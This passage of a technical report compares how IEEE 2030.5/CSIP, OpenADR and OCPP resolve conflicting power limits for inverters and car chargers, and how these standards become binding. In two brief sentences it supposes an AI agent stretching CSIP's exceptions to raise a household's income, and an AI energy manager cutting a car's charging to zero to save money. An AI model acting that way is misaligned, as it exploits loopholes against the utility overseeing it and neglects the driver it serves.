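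If the inverter has received both events before noon, it marks the entire system event as superseded and never carries it out. The default of 10 kW therefore applies from 12:00 to 13:00. The feeder event then sets 1.5 kW until 14:00, when the default returns.

If the feeder event arrives after noon, the inverter is already applying the system limit of 5 kW and continues to do so until 13:00, when it switches to 1.5 kW. At 14:00 the system event still has an hour left, but a superseded event "SHALL NOT be reinstated", so the limit rises to 10 kW.

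| Time | IEEE 2030.5, both events received before noon | IEEE 2030.5, feeder event received after noon | OpenADR, following the Alliance's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–13:00 | 10 kW | 5 kW | 5 kW |
| 13:00–14:00 | 1.5 kW | 1.5 kW | 1.5 kW |
| 14:00–15:00 | 10 kW | 10 kW | 5 kW |
| Most energy it can export | 21.5 kWh | 16.5 kWh | 11.5 kWh |

Under IEEE 2030.5, the system event does not resume in either case. The system event alone would have capped exports at 15 kilowatt-hours, so adding a stricter limit for one hour raises the cap to 16.5 or 21.5 kilowatt-hours. Every inverter on the feeder may also increase its output from 1.5 to 10 kW at 14:00, unless the utility has set a ramp rate or random delay to spread out the change.

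*SunSpec Common Smart Inverter Profile (CSIP) Conformance Test Procedures* (2023), written for the SunSpec Alliance, a trade association of solar and storage companies, supports this reading. In one test, a high-priority event runs from the second minute to the fourth and a lower-priority event from the third to the fifth. To pass, a client that has received both in advance must ignore the lower-priority event completely, even in its last minute, after the high-priority event has ended. Another test introduces the high-priority event while the lower-priority one is running, but the high-priority event ends no earlier than the one it replaces. A client that wrongly resumed old events would therefore pass that test, since none would be left to resume.

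Because of this dependence on timing, two inverters can follow the rules exactly and still have different export limits. Suppose the utility posts the feeder event at 11:55. One inverter checks the server at 11:58, receives both events and may export up to 10 kW for the first hour. Its neighbour checks at 11:54 and not again until 12:04, by which time it is already applying the 5 kW limit, so for that hour it may export only half as much.

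In *IEEE 2030.5*, an article for the SunSpec Alliance, Ganti and Vasudevan (2025) write that CSIP handles overlapping controls with a "deterministic priority system" that ensures predictable outcomes. The outcomes are predictable if one knows what each device received and when, but the utility knows only what it posted. In this example, the outcome can differ between devices for up to an hour. Replies from the devices would reveal the difference, if the utility's server accepts them.

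The IEEE rules make more sense for the situation they seem to be written for, in which a utility changes its plans. The guidance is to keep overlapping events to a minimum and send them only when changing conditions require a new instruction. If the new event replaces an outdated one, reinstating the old one would be a mistake. CSIP applies the same rules to programs at different levels of the grid, where the working group calls overlaps "probably quite common". In that case, the feeder event does not mean that the system-wide problem has gone away.

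A utility can still get the result it wants by sending the feeder's inverters three consecutive events, with limits of 5, 1.5 and 5 kW. The feeder program then has to repeat the system program's limit, and somebody has to update the copy if the original changes. This is manageable when one utility runs both programs but harder when separate companies run them.

### The same afternoon under OpenADR

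Under the OpenADR Alliance's 2025 guidance, the system event might have priority 1 and the feeder event priority 0. The client suspends the system event at 13:00 and resumes it at 14:00, giving the limits intended under both programs: 5, 1.5 and 5 kW. The result is the same whether the feeder event arrives before or after noon, as long as it arrives by 13:00.

The result is better, but it depends on the VEN's own software, since OpenADR does not require a client to resume an event. The guidance is inconsistent because it tells programmers to reinstate suspended events and, in the same paragraph, encourages them to follow the IEEE rules, which forbid it.

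The Alliance's 2019 guidance for version 2.0b avoided the conflict by recommending that servers not send overlapping events for the same control. That advice works with either protocol, since a client that never receives overlapping events needs no rule for handling them. But the same document treats an IEEE rule on superseded events as irrelevant to CSIP, claiming that CSIP contains no function sets with direct control, although IEEE names DER control as one of the two main examples. If specialists comparing the two standards line by line can misread a rule, product teams probably will too.

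For limits, a simpler rule would have worked better than either of these. The inverter could obey the strictest limit in force at any moment, which is 5 kW in the first hour, 1.5 kW in the second and 5 kW in the third. It would not need priorities or a record of suspended events, and the order in which events arrived would not matter. But this rule does not work for every control. If one event sets a battery to charge at 3 kW and another sets it to discharge at 3 kW, neither is stricter, so some ranking is necessary.

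### What the client still decides

CSIP's strict wording still leaves considerable discretion to the software that receives a control. When controls conflict, the client SHALL follow the one with the highest priority, but "subject to the systems capability, contracts and self-protection requirements". Some such exception is unavoidable, because an overheating inverter has to protect itself and only it can measure its own temperature. But the profile does not define the three grounds or require the client to show which one applied. Fixed-rule software will use the exception only where an engineer has programmed it to. An AI agent that aims to maximise a household's income might interpret "capability" or "contracts" more broadly.

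A related gap is that a client's usual replies don't reveal partial compliance. Suppose a site with several inverters can reduce its output only to 2 kW when the limit is 1.5 kW. The exception for capability may excuse the shortfall. In SunSpec's tests, a client reports an event as completed once its duration has elapsed, even if the site exceeded the limit. To detect the excess, the utility has to check the power readings, which the client also supplies. With one instantaneous reading every five minutes, a short excess could go unnoticed. CSIP requires clients to be able to report averages and maximums, but including them is normally optional (a MAY).

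The Common Smart Inverter Profile Working Group expects utilities to avoid conflicts between controls of equal priority. If a conflict occurs, the client SHOULD follow the control it received more recently, but the profile makes the client responsible for deciding. Under IEEE's firmer rule, the event with the later creation time SHALL take precedence.

The two rules can give different answers. Suppose a utility creates a 3 kW limit at 11:40 and a 5 kW limit at 11:50, in two programs of equal primacy, and an inverter reads the 5 kW limit first. The 3 kW limit applies if the inverter goes by order of receipt, but the 5 kW limit applies if it goes by creation time. A cautious programmer would use creation time, because CSIP requires clients to obey all of IEEE 2030.5's event rules, while its rule favoring the event received last is only a SHOULD.

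The household may also be able to override an instruction. IEEE 2030.5 defines an override as a local act by the user, such as pressing a button, and requires the client to respond without the random delay that may apply to other changes. Overrides suit a water heater in a voluntary scheme better than an export limit that protects a feeder. For the export limit, the tariff or contract has to specify whether the user may refuse.

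The largest gap appears when a device takes instructions from several independent companies. The standard lets each server declare its own primacy, and IEEE asks "reputable service providers" to choose a suitable value. IEEE acknowledges that this does not restrain disreputable providers, and mentions coordination among providers or enforcement by regulators as remedies. A company that gave all its programs primacy 0 would outrank competitors that chose higher numbers, just as an OpenADR sender could by giving all its events priority 0.

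CSIP mostly avoids this problem because a single utility creates the programs, assigns their primacy and decides who may connect. Its priority order therefore shows that precise rules can coordinate equipment from many manufacturers under one authority, but it is much weaker evidence that they could settle disputes between senders with competing aims.

### The 2023 revision and the new profile

IEEE has since published a revised standard, IEEE 2030.5-2023. CSIP 2.1 requires the 2018 edition by name, so products that follow it must keep using that edition until the profile changes. IEEE (2025) lists a project for that purpose, P2030.5.1. A committee recommended approving the project in January 2025, with a term until December 2029.

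According to SunSpec Alliance's *IEEE 2030.5 CSIP Sub-Profiles Library* (2026), the IEEE group is removing requirements specific to a jurisdiction, another standard or a type of device, so that the profile can be used beyond California. SunSpec calls the expected result CSIP-2026 and has written nine sub-profiles to restore the detail. These include sub-profiles for energy storage, microgrids, Australian export limits and the old CSIP 2.1, which remains available for existing products. SunSpec published the library in January 2026 with "test" status, meaning companies can try it in demonstration projects and early deployments.

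Several of the changes affect how a device must respond to instructions:

- Export and import limits become available in watts. CSIP 2.1 can limit an inverter's output only as a percentage of capacity or set a target for its power, neither of which directly limits what flows through the meter of a house that also consumes electricity.
- Default settings carry a version number, so that a device can tell when the utility has changed them.
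- The seven settings that govern when an inverter may start supplying the grid have to arrive together. If one is missing, the client SHALL reject them all and notify the server.
- A control can name the categories of device it applies to. A client outside those categories SHALL ignore it silently.

The third change gives devices less discretion over partial compliance, because a device may no longer apply four settings out of seven without telling the utility which ones. The fourth avoids unnecessary messages, but if someone enters an inverter's category wrongly, the server receives nothing from it. The utility would then be unable to distinguish it from an inverter that had lost its connection.

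The sub-profiles partly reverse the principle of eliminating options. A manufacturer that wants to sell in the territory of PG&E, a large California utility, might implement four of them: one for the general inverter standard IEEE 1547, one for import and export limits, one for storage and one for PG&E's metering. These options are easier to manage than those in OpenADR 3 because each has a name and a fixed list of requirements, and a product's certification can show which ones it supports. But some of them overlap. An export limit in watts is "opModMaxLimWInject" in the general sub-profile for import and export limits and "opModExpLimW" in the Australian one, so an inverter for both markets has to recognise two names for nearly the same instruction.

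## What OCPP requires of charging stations

OCPP comes close to requiring charging stations to obey the strictest power limit in force, a simple rule that IEEE 2030.5 lacks. The protocol connects a charging station, the physical unit that a car plugs into, to a management system, the server that a charging company uses to authorise drivers, record sessions and limit power. Version 1.6 calls them "Charge Point" and "Central System".

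According to Open Charge Alliance's *Discover our history*, the Dutch network operators' foundation ElaadNL wanted to install 10,000 charging stations from several manufacturers in 2009. No standard existed for exchanging information with such a mix of stations, so ElaadNL wrote OCPP and published it free of charge in 2010. The protocol has belonged since 2014 to the Open Charge Alliance, a foundation co-founded by the Irish utility ESB and the American start-up Greenlots. CENELEC's *Open charge point protocol 2.1 (fast track)* (2026), a draft European edition of the newest version, still gives a similar reason for an open standard, which is that a station's owner should be able to change networks without replacing the station.

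### Versions 1.6, 2.0.1 and 2.1

| Version | Released | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2015 | Adds smart charging, the control of charging power over time |
| 2.0.1 | 2020 | New message structure; stations can take limits directly from a site's energy manager |
| 2.1 | January 2025 | Extends 2.0.1 with two-way charging and grid-support functions |

OCPP 1.6 is probably still the most widely deployed version. The Open Charge Alliance calls it the worldwide de facto standard, and Bender's *Smart Charging*, a May 2026 guide from a German maker of charge controllers, still assumes that readers know the 1.6 rules. Neither source gives a market share, so this is a judgement.

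Moving from OCPP 1.6 to 2.0.1 takes real work because the two versions are incompatible. The newer versions are also much larger. The draft European edition of 2.1 runs to 2,399 pages, including test cases, and Open Charge Alliance (2025) concedes that small stations with little memory cannot hold all of 2.0.1. Moving from 2.0.1 to 2.1 is easier, since 2.1 mostly adds optional fields. But if only the station or the charging company's server supports 2.1, they exchange 2.0.1 messages, so a new station cannot use the new features until the server supports them too.

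Smart charging is optional in OCPP. An OCPP 1.6 station must implement only the "Core" functions, such as starting and stopping a session, and makers of 2.x products also choose which functions to include. If a station lacks smart charging, the charging company can't limit its power but can still end the session remotely.

For the functions a maker chooses to implement, OCPP 1.6 is stricter than most standards about the word SHOULD. Bradner's definition lets an implementer depart from a recommendation for valid reasons. *Introduction & Scope* (De Leeuw, McMahon and colleagues, 2017), the text of 1.6's second edition, accepts only technical reasons, such as missing hardware, and rules out commercial ones "such as cost of implementation, or likelihood of use".

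### How a station works out its limit

A management system controls power by sending charging profiles, which are schedules of power or current limits. Each profile in version 1.6 has one of three purposes:

- A station maximum (ChargePointMaxProfile) caps all the station's sockets together.
- A default (TxDefaultProfile) applies to new sessions, for instance to prevent charging during the day.
- A session profile (TxProfile) applies to one car and SHALL overrule the default until that session ends.

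A station may hold several profiles with the same purpose. A number called the stack level ranks them, and the highest number wins. At any moment the station goes through four steps:

1. Set aside the profiles that are not valid at that moment.
2. For each purpose, take the remaining profile with the highest stack level.
3. Use the session profile if there is one, and otherwise the default.
4. Compare the result with the station maximum and apply the lower of the two.

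Version 2.0.1 adds a purpose for limits from outside the charging company, which enter the comparison in step 4. The whole calculation is then:

```
limit = min(station maximum,
            outside limit,
            session profile, or the default if there is none)
```

In OCPP, the resulting timetable is called the composite schedule. For example, a station might have a maximum of 32 amperes (A) and a default of 16 A. A car plugs in at 17:00, the charging company sends a session profile of 20 A at 17:30, and an outside limit of 10 A applies from 18:00 to 19:00.

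| Time | Station maximum | Outside limit | Session profile or default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00–17:30 | 32 A | None | 16 A (default) | 16 A |
| 17:30–18:00 | 32 A | None | 20 A (session) | 20 A |
| 18:00–19:00 | 32 A | 10 A | 20 A (session) | 10 A |
| From 19:00 | 32 A | None | 20 A (session) | 20 A |

The change at 17:30 is the easiest to get wrong. The correct value is 20 A, because the session profile replaces the default before the station takes the minimum across purposes. One passage of the 1.6 text instructs programmers to combine the purposes by taking the minimum for each interval, and someone who read only that passage would include the default and get 16 A.

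At least one manufacturer has departed from this rule. *Smart Charging & Profiles*, documentation from the Norwegian charger maker Easee, warns that a car will not charge at all with a default of 0 A and a session profile of 20 A. With a default of 32 A and the same session profile, it gets 20 A. Both results fit a charger that takes the lowest of all the limits, which would give 16 A in the example. Easee suggests a workaround, but a charging company with several brands of station has to know about the difference.

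The step at 18:00 shows a gap in OCPP 1.6, which has no profile purpose for an outside limit. The specification defines the composite schedule as including "possible local limits" but then says these "might be taken into account". A station could therefore charge at 10 A while reporting a schedule of 20 A.

When the outside limit ends at 19:00, the station recalculates from all the valid profiles, so the 20 A limit applies again without anyone reinstating it. The result is the same whether the outside limit arrived at 17:10 or 17:55. Under the IEEE 2030.5 rules, by contrast, a superseded event never resumes, and the order of arrival can change the result.

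The highest stack level takes precedence even if its limit is looser, unlike in the comparison in step 4. This suits calendars, because a default at level 0 can allow full power only at night and at weekends, while another at level 1 makes an exception for a public holiday. In OpenADR's priority and IEEE 2030.5's primacy, a lower number ranks higher, so a programmer who copied the number from either protocol into a stack level would give the most urgent instruction the lowest rank.

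A station cannot hold two profiles with the same purpose and stack level, so a new profile deletes the old one at once, even if the new one takes effect later. For example, the charging company might send a station maximum of 10 A at noon, to apply from 18:00 to 19:00, at the same stack level as the 32 A maximum. The station would then have no maximum from the company between noon and 18:00, or after 19:00. Sending the temporary limit one level higher avoids this.

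Under these rules, the station decides how to divide current between cars. If two cars at one station each have a session profile of 20 A, their combined current SHALL NOT exceed the 32 A maximum, but the station could give each car 16 A, or 20 A to the first and 12 A to the second.

### Limits from outside the charging company

A home energy manager may need to slow the charger because the oven is on, and waiting for the charging company's server would take too long. In OCPP 2.0.1, the energy manager can give the station a limit directly, and the station can then report that limit to the management system. HexDocs' *ocpp/v2_1/datatype/charging_limit*, part of the documentation for a software library that reproduces the official definitions, shows that the report must name the limit's source and may mark the limit as critical for the grid.

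Neither side can raise a limit set by the other. The charging company cannot lift an external limit of 10 A by sending a session profile of 25 A, and the energy manager cannot raise the company's limit of 20 A. This is a good rule for agents that don't trust each other, provided the danger they share is too much power. It doesn't need an agreed ranking, and no agent can draw more power by exaggerating the urgency of a request, whereas in OpenADR and IEEE 2030.5 a sender can claim top priority for everything it sends.

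The rule protects the driver much less. Any party with the right to set a limit can set it to zero, and OCPP does not require that party to justify this. An AI energy manager that focused too narrowly on minimising the electricity bill could leave the car uncharged without breaking a rule. The charging company can at least see from the notice where the limit came from, so someone can complain.

Outside control can also be invisible to the company. In one arrangement in OCPP 2.1, the energy manager sits between the station and the management system and intercepts the OCPP messages. The company's records may then show a limit of 20 A when the station has received 10 A. In a car park, a local controller can sit in the same position and divide a fixed supply among many stations.

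Developers of station software have found this part of the protocol difficult. LF Energy meeting notes show that more than four years after the release of OCPP 2.0.1, developers of the open-source station software EVerest were still discussing how to include outside constraints in the composite schedule.

### When the connection fails

Stations store their profiles and continue to apply them without a connection. An OCPP 1.6 station that goes offline after receiving a session profile SHALL keep to it for the rest of the session. For a session that starts offline, it SHALL use any station maximum and default profiles it has. If it has no profiles, it SHALL charge "as if no constraints apply".

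In the example, a station that loses its connection at 17:45 still drops to 10 A at 18:00 if it has already stored the limit. If the charging company planned to send the limit at 17:50, it won't reach the disconnected station, and the car can keep drawing up to 20 A. Sending limits early is therefore as useful here as for solar inverters. Easee's chargers may not follow the offline rule either, since Easee's *OCPP 1.8.0* restricts session profiles to chargers that are online.

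Version 2.1 allows a more cautious fallback. According to HexDocs' *ocpp/v2_1/datatype/charging_profile*, a profile can specify how many seconds it stays valid while the station is offline, after which the station uses a valid profile at a lower stack level. A charging company could store a station maximum of 10 A at level 0 and one of 32 A at level 1 that lapses after 15 minutes offline. A disconnected station would then fall back to 10 A, and cars would charge slowly until somebody repaired the link. This time limit is optional, and a profile without it stays valid however long the station is offline.

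OCPP also specifies who may charge when the server cannot respond. Under version 1.6, a station MAY accept drivers on a stored list, and MAY accept drivers it does not recognise, so that a network fault doesn't strand paying customers. It MUST reject anyone the list marks as blocked or expired. If the server later rejects a driver whose car is still charging, the station SHOULD stop supplying energy, but the operator MAY allow enough for the car to drive away.

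### Two-way charging and grid support

A charging profile in 2.0.1 sets only a ceiling, and a car that draws nothing complies with it. Version 2.1 adds setpoints, which are targets for the power itself. A positive setpoint tells the car to charge, and a negative one tells it to discharge into the building or the grid. Open Charge Alliance's *What's New OCPP 2.1* (2024) describes eight modes of operation:

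| Mode | What determines the power |
|---|---|
| ChargingOnly | A limit, with no discharging |
| ExternalLimits | Limits from an outside party |
| CentralSetpoint | A target from the management system |
| ExternalSetpoint | A target from an outside party |
| CentralFrequency | Frequent new values from the management system, to help stabilise the grid's frequency |
| LocalFrequency | The station's own measurement of frequency and a curve |
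| LocalLoadBalancing | Readings from a smart meter on the site |
| Idle | Nothing; the car may sleep until a new profile arrives |

A setpoint is an instruction to charge or discharge at a particular power, rather than just a prohibition on drawing too much. The strictest-limit rule cannot resolve a conflict between two setpoints, just as it cannot resolve one between battery commands under IEEE 2030.5. OCPP partly addresses this by recording the mode for each period of the schedule, which determines in advance whether the management system or an outside party chooses the setpoint. The management system can still set hard limits on both charging and discharging.

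Two new profile purposes complicate the calculation further. One adds local generation, so a car with a limit of 20 A and 6 A of surplus solar power could draw 26 A. The other lets a driver request priority charging, which overrules the normal charging profile. In February 2025, the EVerest group's chair said in LF Energy's *Cloud Communication WG* that OCPP 2.1 seemed to lack many of the requirements for setting a different limit on each phase of a three-phase supply. The second edition, released in December 2025, incorporated the corrections published up to then.

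For grid support, OCPP 2.1 treats the car and station as a distributed energy resource. A utility can use the charging company's server to set the power factor, the response to changes in frequency, and the rate at which output may rise after a fault. The station sends alarms back, for example when it detects that the frequency is too high. These functions match settings in IEEE 2030.5 and IEC 61850, another standard for grid equipment. The charging company relays the utility's settings, as in CSIP's "pass-through" aggregation, and has less choice about how to respond than it would with an OpenADR request.

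### One request from the utility to the car

For example, a charging company might have ten single-socket stations in a Baltimore car park. Each is charging a car at 240 volts under a session profile of 20 A, so together they are allowed to draw up to 48 kW. The utility publishes an OpenADR event asking the company to use 24 kW less from 18:00 to 19:00 than it is using now.

The company may be contractually obliged to respond, but the OpenADR event reads as a request either way. Software that doesn't know the contract's terms could treat a compulsory cut as optional and weigh it against the evening's revenue.

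The software next has to turn 24 kW into limits for individual stations. OCPP 1.6 assumes that the management system receives information from the grid operator "in one form or another" and declares the calculation out of scope. Open Charge Alliance's *OCPP IEC 61850 a winning team* (2023) compares OCPP's terms with those of IEC 61850, but that does not help with an OpenADR event. The simplest method is to halve every limit to 10 A. In version 1.6, each station could receive this message:

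```json
{
  "connectorId": 0,
  "csChargingProfiles": {
    "chargingProfileId": 41,
    "stackLevel": 1,
    "chargingProfilePurpose": "ChargePointMaxProfile",
    "chargingProfileKind": "Absolute",
    "validFrom": "2026-07-02T22:00:00Z",
    "validTo": "2026-07-02T23:00:00Z",
    "chargingSchedule": {
      "duration": 3600,
      "startSchedule": "2026-07-02T22:00:00Z",
      "chargingRateUnit": "A",
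      "chargingSchedulePeriod": [
        { "startPeriod": 0, "limit": 10 }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The times are in Coordinated Universal Time, four hours ahead of Baltimore. The profile is at stack level 1, so the permanent 32 A maximum stays in place beneath it. Its purpose also matters, because if the company had changed only the session profiles, a car that replaced another at 18:20 would have started at the 16 A default.

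The request for a result is now a strict limit on a device, and a station that supports smart charging has to obey it. Much of the event's meaning is lost in the conversion, because the profile has no standard field for the utility's name, the reason for the cut or its urgency. Version 2.0.1 can mark a limit as critical for the grid, but only when a station reports an outside limit to the company, not when the company sends the station a profile. If a local energy manager also controls the station, the profile doesn't show whether the limit is a response to an emergency or an attempt to save a few dollars.

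Converting kilowatts to amperes can also introduce errors. Bender's controllers require limits in amperes, but the utility's request was in kilowatts. A limit of 10 A allows 2.4 kW in Baltimore. On a European three-phase supply it allows about 6.9 kW, but only 2.3 kW if the car or the cable can use just one phase.

The station passes the limit to the car through the control pilot, an electrical signal that gives the maximum current at that moment. The signal doesn't indicate how long the limit will last, and the car can't use it to communicate that its driver leaves at 19:00. The newer ISO 15118 standard can carry schedules and the car's needs. But according to a guide by CharIN, an industry association for charging, under the 2014 edition, ISO 15118-2, the car and the station each assume that the other supports schedules and can't detect when it doesn't. If only one of them supports schedules,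 charging may stop.

The car must not draw more than 10 A, but it may draw less. Perhaps three of the ten cars are nearly full and were drawing only 2 A each before the event:

| | Seven cars charging normally | Three nearly full cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 18:00 | 20 A each | 2 A each | 35.0 kW |
| From 18:00 | 10 A each | 2 A each | 18.2 kW |
| Reduction | 16.8 kW | 0 kW | 16.8 kW |

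Every station has obeyed its limit, but the company has delivered only 70% of the cut it calculated because it treated permitted current as actual current. To deliver the full 24 kW, it would have to limit the seven cars to an average of less than 6 A each. The control pilot cannot signal less than 6 A, so at least one car would have to pause, and neither protocol determines which.

Better software can avoid much of this. balanz, an open-source program for sharing power among stations, sets a limit for each car and measures how much current the car draws. If a car draws less than its limit, balanz can give the remainder to another. It also raises limits gradually, by default no more than 3 A every two minutes, so the cars would not all jump back to 20 A at 19:00. This approach depends on measurements, and according to the OCPP 1.6 specification, some stations have no meter.

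| Link | Instruction | Duty on the receiver | What the message leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to charging company (OpenADR) | Use 24 kW less for an hour | None in the protocol; a contract may add one | Whether compliance is compulsory |
| Charging company to station (OCPP) | Draw at most 10 A for an hour | Obey, if the station supports smart charging | Who asked, why and how urgently |
| Station to car (control pilot) | Draw at most 10 A now | Draw no more; free to draw less | How long the limit lasts, and why it applies |

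The chain works better for cutting demand than for raising it. On a sunny day the utility might ask the company to use 24 kW more, to absorb surplus solar power. In OCPP 1.6 the company can raise the limits, but a full car will not draw more power. The company can also try to start sessions for waiting cars with a message called RemoteStartTransaction, which many programmers took for a command. CENELEC's *Open charge point protocol 2.01 ed4 (Fast track)* (2026) explains that it was always a request, since no session can start until someone plugs in a cable, and that 2.0.1 therefore renamed it RequestStartTransaction. In 2.1 the company can use a setpoint to request more consumption directly, but a full battery still cannot take more.

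## Who writes the standards and what makes them binding

A manufacturer does not break the law merely by ignoring a SHALL requirement in OCPP or IEEE 2030.5. The organisations behind these standards can refuse to certify a product or let it use a logo, but they can't keep it off the market. Governments, regulators and utilities can do that through a mandate, which is a law, tariff, licence or funding condition that makes a protocol or a behaviour compulsory. A mandate turns the choices of a private working group into public rules, so it matters who sits in the group and who maintains the text afterwards.

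### Who takes part

The OpenADR Alliance and the Open Charge Alliance each write and own one protocol. For inverters, IEEE publishes IEEE 2030.5 and is rewriting CSIP, the standard's Californian profile, while the SunSpec Alliance writes the tests.

Most participants are companies, and they usually pay to take part. The OpenADR Alliance charges its Adopter members $1,500 a year and reserves a Sponsor class for the first nine members its board approves. The board has five directors, including Mary Ann Piette, who led the work on the first version of OpenADR. The membership is becoming less American. By the Alliance's count, almost 60 organisations joined in 2025, more than a third of them from Japan, China and Korea.

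SunSpec Alliance's *SunSpec Membership Application* lists annual dues of $5,000 for a company, which becomes a Contributing Member, and $1,000 for an individual. It is unclear what individual membership includes. The application offers individuals "personal participation" in work groups, but SunSpec Alliance's *SunSpec 2030.5 Test Procedures Work Group* restricts that group to Contributing Members. SunSpec Alliance's *Mid Year Standards Update*, slides from July 2026, invites all members to attend any meeting. Perhaps individuals may listen but not contribute.

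IEEE has working groups of individual experts and working groups of organisations. In the second kind, only member organisations can vote, under the rules of the institute's standards association (IEEE SA, 2026). Others may observe, may speak if the chair agrees, and can access the group's files except for draft standards.

| Body | Ways to take part | Price of reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenADR Alliance | Membership, at $1,500 a year for Adopters | Free |
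| Open Charge Alliance | Membership, or a liaison place for experts from the IEC | Free |
| SunSpec Alliance | Membership, at $5,000 for a company | Free |
| IEEE | Voting membership of a working group, or observing | Readers must buy the standard |

Households are missing from all four. The best record of who takes part comes from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's large private utilities and asked in 2024 for views on who should maintain CSIP. According to CPUC's *Resolution E-5357* (2024), the utilities, a solar trade association, software and testing companies, and standards groups replied. No consumer organisation replied, and nobody commented on the draft decision.

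Small firms face a different obstacle, probably time more than money. SunSpec's group on CSIP tests has a weekly meeting slot, and California's Smart Inverter Working Group, the state's forum for these questions, meets every two weeks. A firm that cares about both the profile and the tests has to follow IEEE as well. The CPUC recognised this burden and recommended, but did not require, that IEEE and SunSpec let interested parties take part without paying, even if they could not vote. In 2026 the California Solar & Storage Association (CALSSA) quoted SunSpec's members-only rule in its petition to the commission.

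The absence of households may help explain why OCPP lets outside parties cut a driver's charging to zero without a reason, and why CSIP includes exemptions for the utility's server. A consumer representative might have objected to either provision, though there is no way to tell whether that would have succeeded.

### OCPP's fast track to an international standard

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes standards through committees of national delegations. Its members normally develop a text over several drafts. Under the fast track, an outside organisation submits a finished text and the national committees go straight to a vote.

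The Open Charge Alliance took this route with OCPP 2.0.1. According to its *OCPP on fast track to an IEC International Standard* (2024), the IEC sent the text to its national committees on 7 June 2024, and members of its electric vehicle committee were to vote between 26 July and 11 October. A second committee, on data exchange in power systems, received the text for information only. The IEC published the text that December as IEC 63584. The Alliance's *OCPP 2.1 edition 1 is now officially published by IEC* (2025) records that version 2.1 followed a year later as IEC 63584-210. The IEC circulated that version's second edition in 2026 by the same procedure.

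The Alliance gave up very little in exchange, because the IEC adopts each version "as-is" and the Alliance keeps the copyright and control of future development. The licence printed in IEC's *Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP)* (2024) allows national committees to adopt and translate the text, but forbids the IEC to share modified versions. IEC experts can join the Alliance's working groups as liaison members, and IEC committees can comment on drafts. A national committee that wanted every externally imposed limit on charging to come with a reason could ask the Alliance for the change or vote against the whole text, but it could not amend the rule itself.

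There is a good argument for not letting each national committee amend the text, even though this looks like a poor deal for the committees. If they could, a station built to the French edition might not work with a server built to the Japanese one. The arrangement also keeps the text free, since the Alliance still gives away the specification that the IEC sells for 450 Swiss francs. The drawback is that governments that cite the international standard are relying on an organisation in which they have no vote.

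OCPP's status as an international standard does not make it compulsory. The IEC says its publications "have the form of recommendations for international use", and it does not certify that any product follows them. An IEC number mainly makes the protocol easier for a government or public buyer to cite. The OpenADR Alliance has begun working with the IEC to get the same status for OpenADR 3.

### How a voluntary text becomes compulsory

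California's Rule 21 makes standards binding through the terms for connecting to the grid. The CPUC approves the rule as part of each large utility's tariff, and the utilities require applicants to use certified inverters. *Instruction Sheet for Standards and Required Tests for Equipment to Be Certified* (2025), from the state's three large private utilities, PG&E, SCE and SDG&E, sets IEEE 2030.5 as the default protocol for every smart inverter, in the form CSIP defines. The requirement applies to customers seeking a connection, but it also affects manufacturers, because few installers will buy an inverter they can't connect.

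Years passed before the rule took effect. The CPUC adopted the tariff change in April 2017, before anyone had written tests for CSIP. SunSpec wrote them on its own initiative in 2018. QualityLogic's *CA Rule 21 Communications Requirements and Certifications for Smart Inverters* (2020), a white paper from a company that sells test tools, gives the first certification deadline as August 2019 and lists three postponements, the last to June 2020.

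Manufacturers also won a substantive change. CALSSA argued in a petition that IEEE 2030.5 should not be compulsory in the inverter itself, and in *Resolution E-5000* (2019) the CPUC adopted the testing pathway CALSSA had proposed. A manufacturer can still certify the inverter, or a laboratory can confirm that the inverter responds correctly to a gateway or aggregator that has its own CSIP certificate. In the second case, the protocol between the two devices can be proprietary. The mandate therefore stops at the boundary between the utility and the customer's side, as CSIP does.

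Funding conditions bind only those who take the money. The US Federal Highway Administration's 2023 rule for federally funded car chargers (part 680 of title 23 of the federal regulations) required stations to conform to OCPP 1.6 or higher at first, and to OCPP 2.0.1 by 28 February 2024. It also requires that owners be able to switch charging networks without changing the hardware, which is why ElaadNL created OCPP. The California Energy Commission has attached OCPP conditions to its own charger grants. Such conditions have no force while funding is suspended, as it was when the federal government halted its main programme in early 2025. The programme restarted that August with shorter guidance, which left the 2023 rule in place.

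Britain plans to regulate both the products and the companies that control them. The Energy Act 2023 gave ministers the power to set requirements for energy smart appliances, such as heat pumps that respond to signals, and to license businesses that control customers' load remotely. The energy ministry had already led development of PAS 1878, a British Standards Institution specification that incorporates OpenADR. According to EDNA in June 2026, the first phase makes "smart" capabilities compulsory, and a planned later phase would require interoperability in line with OpenADR 3.1. A companion specification would supply the detail, so Britain seems to have accepted that the protocol's text alone is too loose to enforce.

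Several US states instead require new electric storage water heaters to have a communication port that follows a standard called CTA-2045. An installer can plug in a module for whichever protocol the local utility uses. If the protocol changes, the installer can replace the module and keep the heater.

Neither California's flexible demand appliance standards nor section 14a of Germany's energy law specifies a protocol. The California Energy Commission's first standard, which took effect in September 2025, covers controls for swimming pool equipment and requires manufacturers to make products that can shift their electricity use. The state also runs MIDAS, a public database of time-varying prices that devices can check to find when power is cheap, although EDNA notes that its signals effectively travel only one way.

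Under the German rules, in force since January 2024, a network operator facing a local overload may reduce the power of a new heat pump, car charger or similar load to no less than 4.2 kW. An 11 kW car charger would lose more than half of its power. In exchange, the household pays lower network charges, and the operator cannot refuse the connection for lack of local network capacity.

| Route | What happens to those who ignore it | Latest known status |
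|---|---|---|
| Connection tariff: California's Rule 21 | No permission to connect | In force with CSIP 2.1; the CPUC's staff took comments on new tests until September 2026 |
| Funding condition: US federal charger grants | No grant | 2023 rule still in place in August 2025 |
| Product rule and licence: Britain | No right to sell the product or control the load | OpenADR 3.1 requirement still planned in June 2026 |
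| Required behaviour: California's appliance standards | No right to sell the product | In force for pool controls since September 2025 |
| Required behaviour: Germany's section 14a | The household breaches the terms of its connection | In force since January 2024 |

### CSIP after adoption

A regulator that makes someone else's standard compulsory may have no power to keep it up to date, whereas a legislature can amend the laws it passes. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) discovered this with the Common Smart Inverter Profile (CSIP).

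The commission first gave the job to the utilities, ordering PG&E, SCE and SDG&E in a 2016 decision to write the guide that became CSIP and to maintain it collectively. They published version 2.1 in March 2018, with help from the industry, and had not updated it six years later. In the meantime, IEEE revised both the underlying protocol and IEEE 1547, its main standard for connecting small generators, and Australia built its own profile on CSIP. In April 2024, SunSpec and the company Enetrics presented a list of necessary corrections to the Smart Inverter Working Group.

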